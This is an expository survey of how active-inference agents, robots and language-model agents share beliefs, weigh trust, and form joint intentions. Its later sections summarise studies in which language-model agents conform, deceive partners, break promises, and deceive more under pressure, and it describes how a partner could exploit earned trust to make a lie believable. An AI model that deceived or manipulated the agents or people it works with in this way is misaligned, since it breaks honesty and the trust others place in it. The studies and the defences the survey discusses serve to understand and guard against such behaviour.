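The two agents have made six observations between them, all suggesting that the object isn't there, yet they are more certain that it is than when they started. This happens to any belief above 94%, because the exchange raises the agents' confidence more than their observations lower it. Below that level, their confidence falls.

When Çatal and colleagues repeated both simulations with likelihood sharing, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared. They then compared how often either of two agents found the object under each method, running every combination of starting positions and object locations five times. Agents that shared likelihoods did about as well as agents that shared posteriors, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate and agents that moved at random.

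This is less surprising than it looks, because an agent goes where it thinks the object is most likely to be. Its choice depends only on which location ranks first. Çatal and colleagues also usually start their agents with an even spread of belief, which stays even however often the agents count it. The two failures came from starting beliefs chosen to produce them, so the simulations don't show how often agents would get into such a state on their own.

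Likelihood sharing also has drawbacks. A posterior contains everything the sender has learned, so a robot that misses five messages can catch up with the sixth, but the evidence in five missed likelihoods is lost. The method treats each partner as an independent observer, so two robots with the same miscalibrated sensor model would still count one error twice. If robots passed on evidence they had received from others, they would need to record its origin to avoid double counting. Later work has still adopted the method. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya et al., 2025) uses likelihood messages for agents that plan by predicting each other's actions.

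### Counting the common prior once

Robots that are often out of contact need a rule for merging beliefs that have drifted apart since they last spoke. Wu and colleagues consider n robots that learn about an unknown feature θ of their surroundings. They start from a common belief $q_{\text{old}}$, explore separately for a while, and then merge their beliefs $q_1,\dots,q_n$:

$$q_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\propto\;\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i(\theta)}{q_{\text{old}}(\theta)^{\,n-1}}$$

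The product of n beliefs contains their shared prior n times, so dividing by that prior n − 1 times leaves one copy. Suppose two robots each start with a probability of 0.2 that the corridor is blocked, which is −1.39 in log-odds. One hears a beep and its log-odds rise to 0.69, while the other hears nothing and its log-odds fall to −2.89. Adding the two gives −2.20, or a probability of 0.10. Subtracting one copy of the prior gives −0.81, or a probability of 0.31, which is what a single robot would conclude from both readings.

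The robots can get the same result by sending only the change in their beliefs since the last merger and adding the changes to the common belief. This is likelihood sharing over a longer interval. Wu and colleagues prefer it because the result is still a valid belief if a message gets lost, whereas dividing by an outdated common belief can produce impossible values such as a negative precision. They trace the correction to work on sensor networks by Grime and Durrant-Whyte in 1994. The correction is exact only if the robots' sensor errors are independent and their beliefs belong to a family of distributions that can be updated with new evidence by addition, which excludes beliefs stored in a neural network.

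### When robots agree and explore the same place

Robots that merge their beliefs correctly will still duplicate each other's exploration, as the two did with corridor 1, unless they also choose their plans one after another. The size of this second error depends on the sensor. Suppose a teammate is about to take one reading on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, using a sensor that is 90% accurate. A second reading would add 0.21 bits of information on average, but a robot that ignores its teammate expects it to add 0.53 bits.

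Wu and colleagues tested the two corrections separately and together. In one task, three simulated rovers looked for valuable rocks on a small grid over 1,000 trials. A rover earned 10 points for sampling a good rock and lost 10 for a bad one, and half the rocks were good. Rovers that did not communicate earned 28.0 on average. Rovers that merged their beliefs naively earned 31.4, as did rovers that merged them correctly, so making the beliefs exact did not increase the reward. When the rovers also chose their plans in order, taking earlier plans into account, they earned 34.2, and the number of times several rovers checked the same rock in the same round fell from 10.1 to 5.8. Rovers that knew from the start which rocks were good earned 43.7.

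This matches the hidden-object search, where better beliefs did not bring better results. But Wu and colleagues also tested a wrong prior, in which all the rovers initially gave each rock only an 18% chance of being good. With this prior, the reward was 30.9 with correct merging and 26.5 with naive merging, and the accuracy of the rovers' beliefs was 0.95 instead of 0.72. Naive merging did worse because it counted the wrong prior again at every exchange.

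The correction mattered even with a good prior when robots had to map a field, such as the temperature across a room. Three robots with a limited travel budget took measurements along their paths and merged their beliefs every round. The table gives the average error of the final map over 100 runs, on artificial fields and on readings from temperature sensors in a Berkeley laboratory.

| Method | Artificial fields | Real temperatures |
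|---|---|---|
| Naive merging, separate plans | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| Naive merging, coordinated plans | 0.564 | 0.684 |
| Exact merging, separate plans | 0.330 | 0.589 |
| Exact merging, coordinated plans | 0.129 | 0.354 |
| Each robot explores its own part of the area | 0.131 | 0.292 |
| Fixed sweep, like mowing a lawn | 0.310 | 0.357 |

Naive merging did so badly here because it tripled the weight of the prior in every round. The robots soon believed they knew the field, expected to learn nothing more from measuring it, and stopped exploring. This is a particular danger for active inference agents because their curiosity depends on their uncertainty, so an agent that is falsely certain won't look for the evidence that would correct it.

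On the real temperatures, the best method was to divide the area between the robots. Wu and colleagues explain that their model fitted these data poorly, so plans based on it were worse than plans that ignored it. Sending evidence can also take more data than sending raw measurements. In the mapping task, a robot's evidence message took about 19 kilobytes, while the measurements behind it took about 17 bytes. However, the receiver of an evidence message doesn't need to know how the sender's sensor works.

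### Agents that choose whom to read

In the simulations described so far, agents cannot choose whom to listen to. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) adds that choice. Its agents form a small social network and consider two rival claims, only one of which can be true. At each step, an agent posts a hashtag supporting one claim and reads the latest hashtag from a neighbour it chooses. It uses what it reads to update its beliefs about the claims and about what that neighbour thinks.

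An agent that minimises expected free energy reads the neighbour it expects to learn most from. Albarracin and colleagues turned this curiosity into confirmation bias by changing the A array, so that the agent expects a hashtag to be more informative if it comes from a neighbour who is right. The agent can't know who is right, so it judges by its own current belief, and the neighbours who agree with it look like the best sources. The parameter γ sets the strength of this bias. In their formula, an agent with a γ of 3 expects a neighbour who is right to post the hashtag matching that neighbour's belief 80% of the time, and an agent with a γ of 9 expects this 98% of the time. For a neighbour who is wrong, the figure is 73% whatever the value of γ.

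They ran 100 simulations of 15 agents for each setting, varying γ and the probability that any two agents have a link. They measured polarisation as the gap between the highest and lowest belief in the first claim after 100 steps. When only a fifth of the possible links existed, groups polarised whatever the value of γ, since agents with no connection to each other had nothing to make them agree. Denser networks tended towards consensus, but with a strong bias, most runs polarised even when 80% of the links existed. On the whole, network density mattered more than the bias.

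In some runs, each time an agent read a neighbour, it became more likely to read that neighbour again. The faster this habit formed, the more the group polarised, even when γ was low. The evidence on volatility is less clear. Albarracin and colleagues predicted that agents that expected their neighbours to change their minds often would check on all of them more frequently, and so polarise less. In their results, they report the opposite for γ below about 6.6 and no clear effect above it, but in their discussion they say that volatility counteracts polarisation. The polarisation measure is also crude, because one dissenter among fifteen agents can produce the same gap as an even split.

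The simulated world contains no fact that would make either claim true, and the agents observe only each other's posts, so those that reach consensus have no better reason for their belief than those that polarise. In the example runs, 30 agents started with beliefs between 40% and 60%, and groups of them ended up highly certain of one claim. Their position is much like that of the two robots with broken sensors, except that they exchange hashtags instead of probabilities. Each hashtag reflects what its author concluded from other agents' hashtags, but the reader treats it as new evidence about the claim. Under likelihood sharing, these agents would have nothing to post because they have no observations of their own.

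### Agreement among language models

Groups of language models also become more unanimous without becoming more accurate, though they don't explicitly add log-odds. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, judge whether computer programs were correct. The models first voted without seeing each other's answers. They voted again in three further rounds, each time after seeing the other six verdicts with a short extract of the reasoning behind them.

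Shu followed 291 programs through every round of discussion. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of them before the discussion, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4% over the three rounds. Before the discussion, at least one judge dissented on 16 of the majority's 24 wrong verdicts, which gave some warning of the error. After three rounds, all 22 wrong verdicts were unanimous. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection and cited the majority's opinion. The effect on hard cases is unknown, because Shu excluded 309 of the original 600 programs when some judge's answer was unreadable, and these were disproportionately the ones that the judges disagreed about.

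Shu's control experiments suggest that the mechanism is mostly different from self-doubt, despite the resemblance. When the judges took a second look with no information about the others, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6% on a matched set of 280 programs, about 80% of the rise that the full discussion produced. Likelihood sharing completely stops the robots' confidence from growing because that growth comes only from messages, but it couldn't stop judges from converging when they had received no message. The other judges did influence which way a judge changed its mind. When Shu replaced their verdicts with random ones, 89.5% of the changes still went towards the displayed majority. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes a similar separation by first testing whether an agent changes its answer when it reconsiders alone.

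Language-model agents may also differ from robots in whether they keep their original opinion. When robots add posteriors, a robot's own evidence and the confidence it takes from others merge into one number, and a robot that kept only this number could not recover what it saw. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise internally. If so, a dissenting view might be recoverable even after the agent has stopped expressing it.

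*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulates a feedback loop closer to the robots', in which people learn from a language model while the model learns from them. In one simulation, the group converged on a wrong belief with inflated confidence. In another, which had no correct answer, the group still became very confident, and its average belief that Barack Obama is a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89.

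Language models also share something like the robots' common prior. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the consequence for voting. If N agents are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their answers, the variance of the share of correct votes is

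$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

N agents with correlation ρ therefore count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges count as 1.75, and any number of judges would count as fewer than two. Exchanging likelihoods wouldn't help much, because the common bias affects how each model interprets the evidence as well as its prior beliefs.

Shu recommends checking the judges' answers before they reconsider or see each other's verdicts. To test this, Shu ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and replaced one judge's vote with the result, trying every judge in turn. Before the discussion, this changed the majority verdict in 8 of 2,037 cases, each time from wrong to right. After one or more rounds, it never changed the verdict, because almost no votes were close.

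Agents that answer independently can still make the same mistake if they have all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that groups reading a common feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge that could see the original material. The paper suggests that agents which pass on summaries should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. An agent that received the same conclusion from five others could then see whether it came from five sources or one.

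## Trust as the weight given to another agent's messages

Knowing that a conclusion came from five separate sources helps only if those sources are reliable. One can treat an agent's trust in a source as the precision it gives to that source's messages. The simulated lookouts could not set this precision separately for each caller, so one overconfident caller could outweigh two others.

### How reliability sets the weight

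Suppose a warehouse robot's partner reports whether a corridor is blocked or clear, and each report is true with probability r, whatever the state of the corridor. The robot can treat the partner as another sensor, with r as the entries of its A array. By Bayes' theorem, a report then changes the log-odds of what it claims by

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The table shows what happens when the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the corridor is blocked and its partner reports "blocked".

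| Partner's reliability (r) | Change in log-odds | Robot's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +4.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | +2.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.03 |

The robot ignores a partner with a reliability of 0.5, whose reports are no better than coin tosses. A partner that lies nine times out of ten is as informative as one that tells the truth nine times out of ten, because the robot can believe the opposite of what it hears.

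Adjusting precision alone would not achieve this. If the robot's A array assumes an honest partner, lowering the precision to its minimum of zero only lets the robot ignore a liar. To make use of the lies, it has to learn that the partner's "blocked" means "clear". Reversing reports in this way works less well when there are more than two possible answers. If a caller always names one of the eight wrong locations around the lookouts, chosen at random, each call rules out only the location named and provides 0.12 nats of information, compared with 2.20 for an honest call. A liar that discovers its partner is reversing its reports can also mislead that partner by telling the truth.

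### Nine true reports and a lie

The robot usually has to learn r from experience. If it starts out thinking that all values of r are equally likely, then after h true reports and l false ones its estimate is

$$r=\frac{h+1}{h+l+2}$$

After nine true reports, r is 10/11. If the tenth report is a lie about a corridor the robot has no opinion about, the robot assigns the lie a probability of 91%. When it discovers the lie, r falls only to 10/12, so it would assign another such lie a probability of 83%.

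If the partner keeps lying in one of every ten reports, the estimate will correctly settle at 0.9. But the robot would be wrong to assume that the lies occur at random, like a sensor's false beeps. A partner can tell the truth about nine corridors that nobody needs and lie about the one that both robots want. The robot could keep a separate count for important corridors, but that count would start at 0.5, so the robot would at first ignore its partner when help would be most valuable.

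A robot can judge a partner's reports better by modeling the partner's motives than by keeping a single reliability score. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its partner is a rival. A friend always tells the truth. A rival tells the truth about corridors it doesn't need, but always reports "blocked" for one it wants to itself. Nine true reports about unwanted corridors leave the 0.3 unchanged, since a rival would have made them too. If the partner then reports that a corridor it might want is blocked, the robot is 77% confident that it is. If the partner reports that the same corridor is clear, the robot can be certain, because a rival would have reported it blocked. A single reliability score would give both reports the same weight, 91%.

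This requires the robot to make more assumptions. It has to know which corridors a rival would want and how likely a rival is, and if it considers a rival impossible, it will believe the lie completely.

### Inferring motives from what a partner does

An agent can also learn about a partner's motives from its actions. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014) simulated an investor playing 32 rounds of a simplified trust game. In each round, the investor puts a larger or smaller part of its wage into a joint venture, and its partner decides how much to give back. If both cooperate, each gets 26 units. If the investor cooperates but the partner keeps most of the proceeds, the investor gets 10 and the partner 42. If the investor holds back, it gets 21 or 18, depending on the partner.

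The investor assumes that its partner is either prosocial or antisocial, and that a prosocial partner values cooperation beyond the money it brings. At first it considered the two equally likely. Its partner was antisocial, and the investor became confident of this in about ten rounds and cooperated less, though still fairly often. The investor's preferences favour cooperation, which Moutoussis and colleagues compare to giving someone the benefit of the doubt.

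The partner in this simulation was easy to judge because it had no reason to hide its character. It responded only to the immediate payoff and formed no beliefs about the investor. An antisocial partner that cooperated for the first ten rounds would probably have passed as prosocial. Moutoussis and colleagues list the partner's simplicity among the limits of their model, but also point out that people do not reason very deeply in this game. Only about a quarter of human investors reason as far as two steps when considering what the other player believes about them.

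*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that infers how much its partner reciprocates and cares about others. A partner that does not return the agent's concern can still exploit it.

### Confidence in one's model of a partner

Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, apply active inference to people who work with robots. You feel in control of your arm when it moves as you predicted. They propose that trusting a robot is similar, because you act through the robot and the results match your predictions. On their account, trust is the precision of plans that involve another agent, meaning the confidence placed in those plans.

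Schoeller and colleagues leave open which part of the generative model carries this precision. It might be the B array, so that trusting you means having precise beliefs about how you will respond to my actions, which lets me plan far ahead. It might be the A array, because I could know what you are up to and still find your behaviour ambiguous. Or it might be my beliefs about which plans are worth considering. The reliability score r belongs to A. They suggest fitting models to people's choices and checking which kind of precision matches established measures of trust, but report no simulation or experiment of their own.

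They describe trust as confidence in "something behaving in beneficial ways that we can highly predict", and explain the prediction in more detail than the benefit. They note that people infer shared goals from shared behaviour, so users more readily accept a robot that mimics them, but a machine with other goals could mimic them just as well. They also warn that relying too much on a system can cause accidents, and suggest boredom as a sign of over-reliance. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, which discusses accounts of trust as mutual predictability, recalls an older objection about a man who relies on a notebook instead of his memory. An enemy could write false entries in it, and he would trust them as much as his own.

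Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, modelled an agent's confidence in individual partners. The agent plays a trust game with four scripted partners: a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter and one that responds roughly at random. In each round it chooses a partner and invests up to 5 of its 10 units. An investment of *a* units gains *a*/2 if the partner cooperates and loses *a* otherwise, so investing pays only if the partner cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. Each partner's behaviour also depends on whether its stance towards the agent is trusting, neutral or hostile. A partner's trust builds slowly with large investments and is quickly destroyed by small ones.

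The agent keeps a separate generative model and a separate level of confidence for each partner. After each response, it changes its confidence according to

$$\phi=\alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{0.5}$$

where p is the probability it had given to that response and α sets how strongly it reacts. With α at 1, a response it had thought 90% likely adds 0.59, and one it had thought 10% likely subtracts 1.61. Higher confidence makes the agent follow its preferred plans for that partner more decisively, but doesn't change what it believes about the partner. A partner that reliably defects therefore earns as much confidence as one that reliably cooperates. This is sensible, because the agent is confident that it should not invest.

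Shah and Pashea ran 30 simulations of 200 rounds for each version of the agent. Confidence was closely related to how well the agent had predicted a partner (a partial correlation of −0.66 with surprise) and hardly at all to how much it had earned (0.09). The agent computes its confidence from surprise, so the correlation with surprise is partly built in. The agent that used its confidence earned 2,003 units on average, and the one that only recorded it earned 1,967, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that never invested would have earned 2,000. Using confidence did not steer the agent away from the exploiter. It chose the exploiter in 24.4% of rounds, compared with 22.6% for an agent without the mechanism.

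In another experiment, the exploiter cooperated 70% of the time until round 31, then 10% of the time. Over 120 rounds, the agent with the mechanism earned 58 units more than the one without it. But the confidence it had built up before the change kept affecting its choices afterwards, because it could not infer that this confidence was out of date. Shah and Pashea propose adding a way to detect such changes. The change in their experiment came on a fixed schedule, and a partner that could watch the agent's confidence grow and choose when to turn hostile would be a harder test.

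### What a costless message can convey

The partners in these games act but do not send messages, so they cannot lie. Economists have studied lying as part of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, aren't binding and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a case in which a sender has information that a receiver needs before acting, and the two want somewhat different actions.

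Suppose a robot tells a dispatcher how long it needs at a charger. Its need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The dispatcher wants to grant exactly the time needed, but the robot wants 6 minutes more. If the dispatcher believed every request, the robot would add 6 minutes to each one. The dispatcher would then subtract 6, so the robot would add more, and the dispatcher could no longer infer the robot's need from an exact request.

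Vague requests can still work. Suppose the robot says only whether it needs more or less than 18 minutes, and the dispatcher grants the middle of the range, which is 39 or 9 minutes. A robot that needs exactly 18 wants 24, and both grants are 15 minutes away from that, so it has nothing to gain from either answer. Robots that need less prefer the grant of 9, and robots that need more prefer 39, so all of them tell the truth. In the notes for *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) of an MIT course on game theory, the general condition for neighbouring cut-off points θ is

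$$\theta_{n+1}=2\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}+4b$$

where b is the extra amount the sender wants. The table applies it to the charger and gives the most informative honest arrangement in each case. The last column is the standard deviation of the dispatcher's error.

| Extra minutes the robot wants | What it can credibly say | Minutes granted | Dispatcher's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its exact need | Exactly that | 0 |
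| 3 | Under 8, 8 to 28, or over 28 | 4, 18 or 44 | 7.6 |
| 6 | Under 18 or over 18 | 9 or 39 | 10.5 |
| 15 or more | Nothing useful | 30 | 17.3 |

The further the robot's interests diverge from the dispatcher's, the less the robot can convey. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval contains the truth. Their result still stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected part of a proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. There is also always an equilibrium in which the dispatcher ignores every message, so the robot has no reason to make its messages informative.

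The dispatcher knows how much extra time the robot wants and interprets its messages accordingly, so it isn't deceived like the robot that trusted its partner's record and believed a lie. But information is still lost, which leaves the robot worse off too. A robot that wants 6 extra minutes typically ends up 12 minutes away from the time it would like, whereas it would always be 6 minutes away if it could commit to telling the truth. The robot and dispatcher share the same model of the situation, including how likely each need is and what each of them wants, but the difference in their preferences is enough to prevent the robot from communicating most of what it knows.

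In Wolitzky's notes, messages achieve nothing if one party's gain is always the other's loss. But a seller who only wants to make a sale can help a buyer who will buy at most one of two products by saying which is better. The seller has no reason to lie about the comparison, because he doesn't care which product he sells. In Wolitzky's example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and benefits both parties.

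### Deception among language-model agents

Artificial agents already mislead each other in experiments. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents playing the party game Among Us. It counts hiding information and inviting a wrong belief as deception, along with making false claims. An agent that misled its partners only by leaving things out would keep a perfect record under the method that produced 10/11.

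In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents played a game about sustainability and could declare what they intended to do. The declarations helped the group by letting agents anticipate one another, but they also let agents manipulate their neighbours. Agents manipulated more when they were explicitly permitted to deceive. They almost never resorted to backstabbing, described in the paper as the worst form of lying.

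Agents that bid for work in *Evolving Deception* (2026) had a deception rate above 0.84 even when their instructions did not mention deception. When permitted to deceive, they did so more in their bids, but this did not help them win. Bidders that deceived selectively did better, which is a reason to worry about agents that learn from their results. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

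*DecepEval* (2026) tests how agents behave in professional tasks generally, not specifically towards other agents. It compares a neutral version of each task with one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. All nine frontier models deceived more often in the altered versions, including those that seldom did so in the neutral ones. An agent that had learned a model's reliability from neutral tasks would therefore trust it too much when the model had something to gain. The rates in these studies depend on the scenarios, so they don't predict how often agents in another system would lie.

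### Defences and their price

The most direct defence is to make messages checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that a sender can withhold but not falsify at the other. Suppose the charging robots could show the dispatcher a tamper-proof battery reading. The neediest robots would show theirs. The dispatcher would then assume that any robot that showed nothing needed charging less than they did, so the neediest of the remaining robots would show theirs too, and so on until nearly all had done so. This recovers the information lost under cheap talk, but somebody has to build the meter and protect it from tampering. A digital signature is easier to provide, but it proves only who sent a message.

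If a receiver can check a report only by going to look, checking every report would make the reports pointless. Checking a random sample takes less time and can still deter lying. If a sender would gain 5 minutes from a lie and lose 45 if discovered, checking slightly more than one report in ten makes lying a net loss on average. The sender must not be able to predict the checks, and the penalty must be large enough to deter the most tempting lie. Otherwise, the sender will report honestly only until it has a chance to tell that lie.

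Costly signals can help when nobody can check the facts. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work showing that communication can improve if the sender can give up something of value that nobody else receives. Suppose the charger is worth 10 units to a robot that needs it urgently and 4 to any other robot, and that a robot must give up 5 units to request it. Only robots with an urgent need will ask, so the dispatcher learns which they are, but every honest request wastes half of the charger's value. The method fails if a robot without an urgent need has some other reason to value the charger at more than 5 units.

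A reputation system, which gives agents a record of each other's past behaviour, made deception less effective in the sustainability game. But the partner in the earlier example used its good reputation to make its lie believable. Reputation deters a lie only if the sender expects to lose more in future dealings than it gains now and can't come back under a new name. Receivers can make new names useless by ignoring newcomers, but then they also ignore the honest ones.

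Receivers can also limit how far any one message moves them. Weighting messages by reliability does this automatically, since a partner with an r of 0.9 can change the log-odds by at most 2.20, however certain it claims to be. The lookouts could do the same by assuming that every call has a one in ten chance of being worthless, which means mixing it with an even spread over the nine locations. The group's belief in location 7, which the third lookout falsely claims to be 99.9% sure of, then falls from 61% to 6%, and its belief in location 2, which the two honest lookouts named, rises to 94%.

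The limit also reduces the influence of an honest agent that is certain. If the third lookout were telling the truth and the other two could see nothing, the group would be 91% sure of location 7 instead of 99.9%. Because the limit applies to each agent separately, someone who controls ten agents can have them all send the same lie and move the log-odds ten times as far, just as enough traitors can defeat Byzantine agreement. To prevent this, receivers need to know which agents have the same owner.

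## Shared expectations of the future as joint intention

An agent can trust everything its partner reports without the two acting together. Suppose two people are walking side by side up a hill. They may be friends out for a walk, or strangers who happen to have the same pace. The two cases could look identical on film, and in both, each walker may correctly expect the other to carry on to the top. Philosophers have tried to explain what the friends have that the strangers lack. Some researchers in active inference propose that part of the answer is a shared expectation of what will happen next.

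### Walking together

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the friends have ordinary individual intentions that interlock. Each intends that they walk up the hill together and that this come about through both their intentions, and both know this. Their plans must also fit together. If one means to go by the ridge and the other by the valley, their shared intention gives them a reason to settle on a route. A gangster who intends that he and a rival go to New York together, with the rival in the boot of the car, doesn't share an intention with the rival, because his plan bypasses the rival's own intentions.

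John Searle argued in 1990 that individual intentions never add up to a collective one. He imagined business graduates who have all learned that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to help humanity this way and knows that the others will too. They are acting together if they made a pact on graduation day to do this, but each is acting alone if they made no pact, even though their goals and expectations are the same in both cases. Searle concluded that "we intend" is a basic state of individual minds that cannot be reduced to a set of "I intend"s.

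Margaret Gilbert starts from what the friends owe each other. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other can fairly complain, though a stranger could not. According to Gilbert, the friends have made a joint commitment, perhaps without stating it, and neither can cancel it alone.

### Husserl's account of the present

The active inference proposal begins with Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the descriptive study of conscious experience. Husserl asked how we hear a melody instead of a string of separate notes. He answered that the present moment includes a little of the past and the future. The note you hear now is the primal impression. Retention keeps the notes that have just passed in your present experience, and protention anticipates the next one. Both are implicit, unlike the explicit acts of remembering last year's concert or looking forward to next week's.

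If the next note is the one you anticipated, it fulfils your protention, and if not, it frustrates it. Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, give the example of someone who walks around an oak tree and finds a sign on the back of it. The surprise leaves a trace in the person's background knowledge, so the sign will be no surprise next time. Husserl described such traces as sediment. The 2022 paper matches his terms with parts of a generative model:

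| Husserl's term | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| Raw sensory material, which one never experiences directly | Observation |
| What one perceives | Inferred hidden state |
| Sedimented knowledge | Parameters, such as the arrays A and B |
| Retention | Beliefs about earlier states, which feed into the present one |
| Protention | Prediction of the next observation, or the transitions in B behind it |
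| Fulfilment or frustration | Low or high free energy when the observation arrives |

For example, if a listener gives the right note a probability of 0.9 and a wrong note 0.02, hearing the right note produces a surprise of 0.11 and hearing the wrong one produces 3.9. Albarracin and colleagues call the mapping a first sketch and leave open which part of the model best corresponds to protention.

They also match the preference array, C, with a person's values. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, by three of the same researchers and three others, instead compares C with fulfilment and frustration. If someone knows a tune well and hates it, each note fulfils her expectations under the earlier mapping but frustrates them under the later one.

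### What the members of a group would share

To explain shared goals, the 2024 paper extends protention from one mind to a group. The members share sedimented content, the implicit knowledge in their models' parameters, rather than the forecast each makes at a given moment. Two musicians who know the same piece share protentions in this sense before they start playing.

People can acquire this common content by talking, by having similar experiences, or from traces that others leave, such as an unofficial path that walkers have worn through a park. You can guess that someone in a white coat near a hospital is a doctor, even if you have never worn one, because you assume that the coat means the same to the wearer as to you. Albarracin et al. suggest that, beyond making similar predictions, each member also has expectations about the others' future states of mind.

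### A small example of the mathematics

The researchers express this in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. They describe an agent's boundary with a polynomial in which each term stands for something the agent can do, and the exponent lists what it might then sense. Suppose a robot can switch its camera on, in which case it sees that a corridor is blocked or clear, or switch it off and see nothing:

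$$p=y^{2}+y$$

The term y² is the camera on, with two possible readings, and y is the camera off, with one. An ordinary Markov blanket has the same sensory states whatever the agent does, whereas here they depend on the action, just as you don't expect to see with your eyes closed. Two such robots side by side have the boundary

$$p\otimes p=y^{4}+2y^{2}+y$$

With both cameras on there are four possible pairs of readings, with one on there are two, and with both off there is one.

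Next, the robots need a model of how the world responds. A response rule fixes the readings for every combination of actions. Two robots have 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 possible rules, including some in which one robot's lamp dazzles the other's camera. A robot that models only itself has two possible rules and two possible actions, so it spreads its prediction over four possibilities. A robot that models the pair spreads its prediction over 16 rules and four joint actions, or 64 possibilities. With three robots, there are 32,768 possibilities.

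Each robot's prediction covers its own actions, its partner's actions and the world's response to both. A theorem about these polynomials guarantees that every member's model has the same form, so the researchers can ask whether the models agree.

The researchers use sheaves, which describe when partial pieces of information fit together. Suppose two robots must carry a crate. Robot A has expectations about the loading bay and the junction, and robot B about the junction and the lift. If A expects "door open, turn left" and B expects "turn left, lift waiting", they agree where their expectations overlap, and the only joint expectation that contains both is "door open, turn left, lift waiting". If B instead expects to turn right, no joint expectation contains both. The researchers plan to treat each agent's whole view of the world as a structured space, called a topos, and to glue the compatible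 views into a "consensus topos" that represents the world as the group understands it.

Gluing separate expectations into one joint forecast is harder when they are probabilistic. Suppose three robots must each take the left or the right corridor. Robot A expects A and B to go the same way, B expects B and C to go the same way, and C expects A and C to go different ways. Each robot's forecast covers two robots and gives each a 50% chance of going left, so any two forecasts agree about the robot they both cover. But if A goes the same way as B, and B the same way as C, then A and C must go the same way, so no joint forecast fits all three. The 2024 paper acknowledges that uncertainty complicates shared goals.

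In the published peer reviews of *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, one reviewer noted that the paper contained no empirical evidence. The researchers largely agreed and replied that it does not yet offer a specific, testable model.

### Inferring a joint goal from movement

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates two agents in a 21-cell maze with a red button and a blue one. The agents start at opposite ends and succeed only if both finish at the same button. Each can take a three-move route through the middle, which doesn't reveal its choice of button until the last move, or a five-move route around the edge, which reveals it at once.

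Each agent has a belief about the joint goal, which can be both agents at red, both at blue, or either of two mixed outcomes. It updates this belief by watching where its partner goes, assuming the partner moves efficiently. For example, if the partner is three times as far from blue as from red, red gets a weight of 0.75 as the partner's goal and blue gets 0.25. When the partner is in the middle corridor, each colour gets 0.5.

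In the first simulation, the two agents began undecided between two joint goals, "both red" and "both blue". They carried their beliefs about the joint goal from one trial to the next, with confidence capped at 70%. In 100 runs of 15 trials, the agents at first came to favor different goals, but their beliefs quickly converged, and from then on they almost always succeeded. In an example run of 100 trials, the experimenters occasionally changed one agent's mind, and the pair then usually failed for one or a few trials before agreeing again.

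The agents also learned after each trial whether they had succeeded, so they might have converged by trial and error. Maisto and colleagues checked this by removing the information that an agent's position gives about its goal. Performance fell sharply, and the agents kept switching between colours.

In the second simulation, only one agent, the leader, knew the right colour. For about the first five trials, it was most likely to take the long route, which showed the follower where to go. From the tenth trial, it was most likely to take the short route. People in a similar experiment also took the short route only when they thought their partner had little doubt left.

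The leader signals without being programmed to. Its model has a variable for the joint goal, which includes what the follower will do, so the leader is uncertain when the follower is. The long route reduces this uncertainty, and expected free energy rewards plans that do so. When Maisto and colleagues removed this reward, the leader signalled much less and the pair improved more slowly.

The simulations show two agents settling on which goal to pursue together, but not how they come to have a joint goal. Both agents prefer to end at the same button because the designers gave them that preference. Each agent also receives the other's actions directly, so it doesn't have to infer them. Maisto and colleagues leave competition for future work. A leader that wanted the follower to fail could start along the long route to red and then turn back, which would mislead the follower because it assumes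 its partner moves efficiently.

### Planning around a partner without messages

Pitliya et al. object that agents do not always have identical goals, and that a partner's position does not always reveal its goals. They gave one agent a theory of mind, a separate model of its partner. The agent keeps beliefs about its own situation and the world, and about its partner's situation and what its partner believes about the world, so it can represent a partner that is mistaken.

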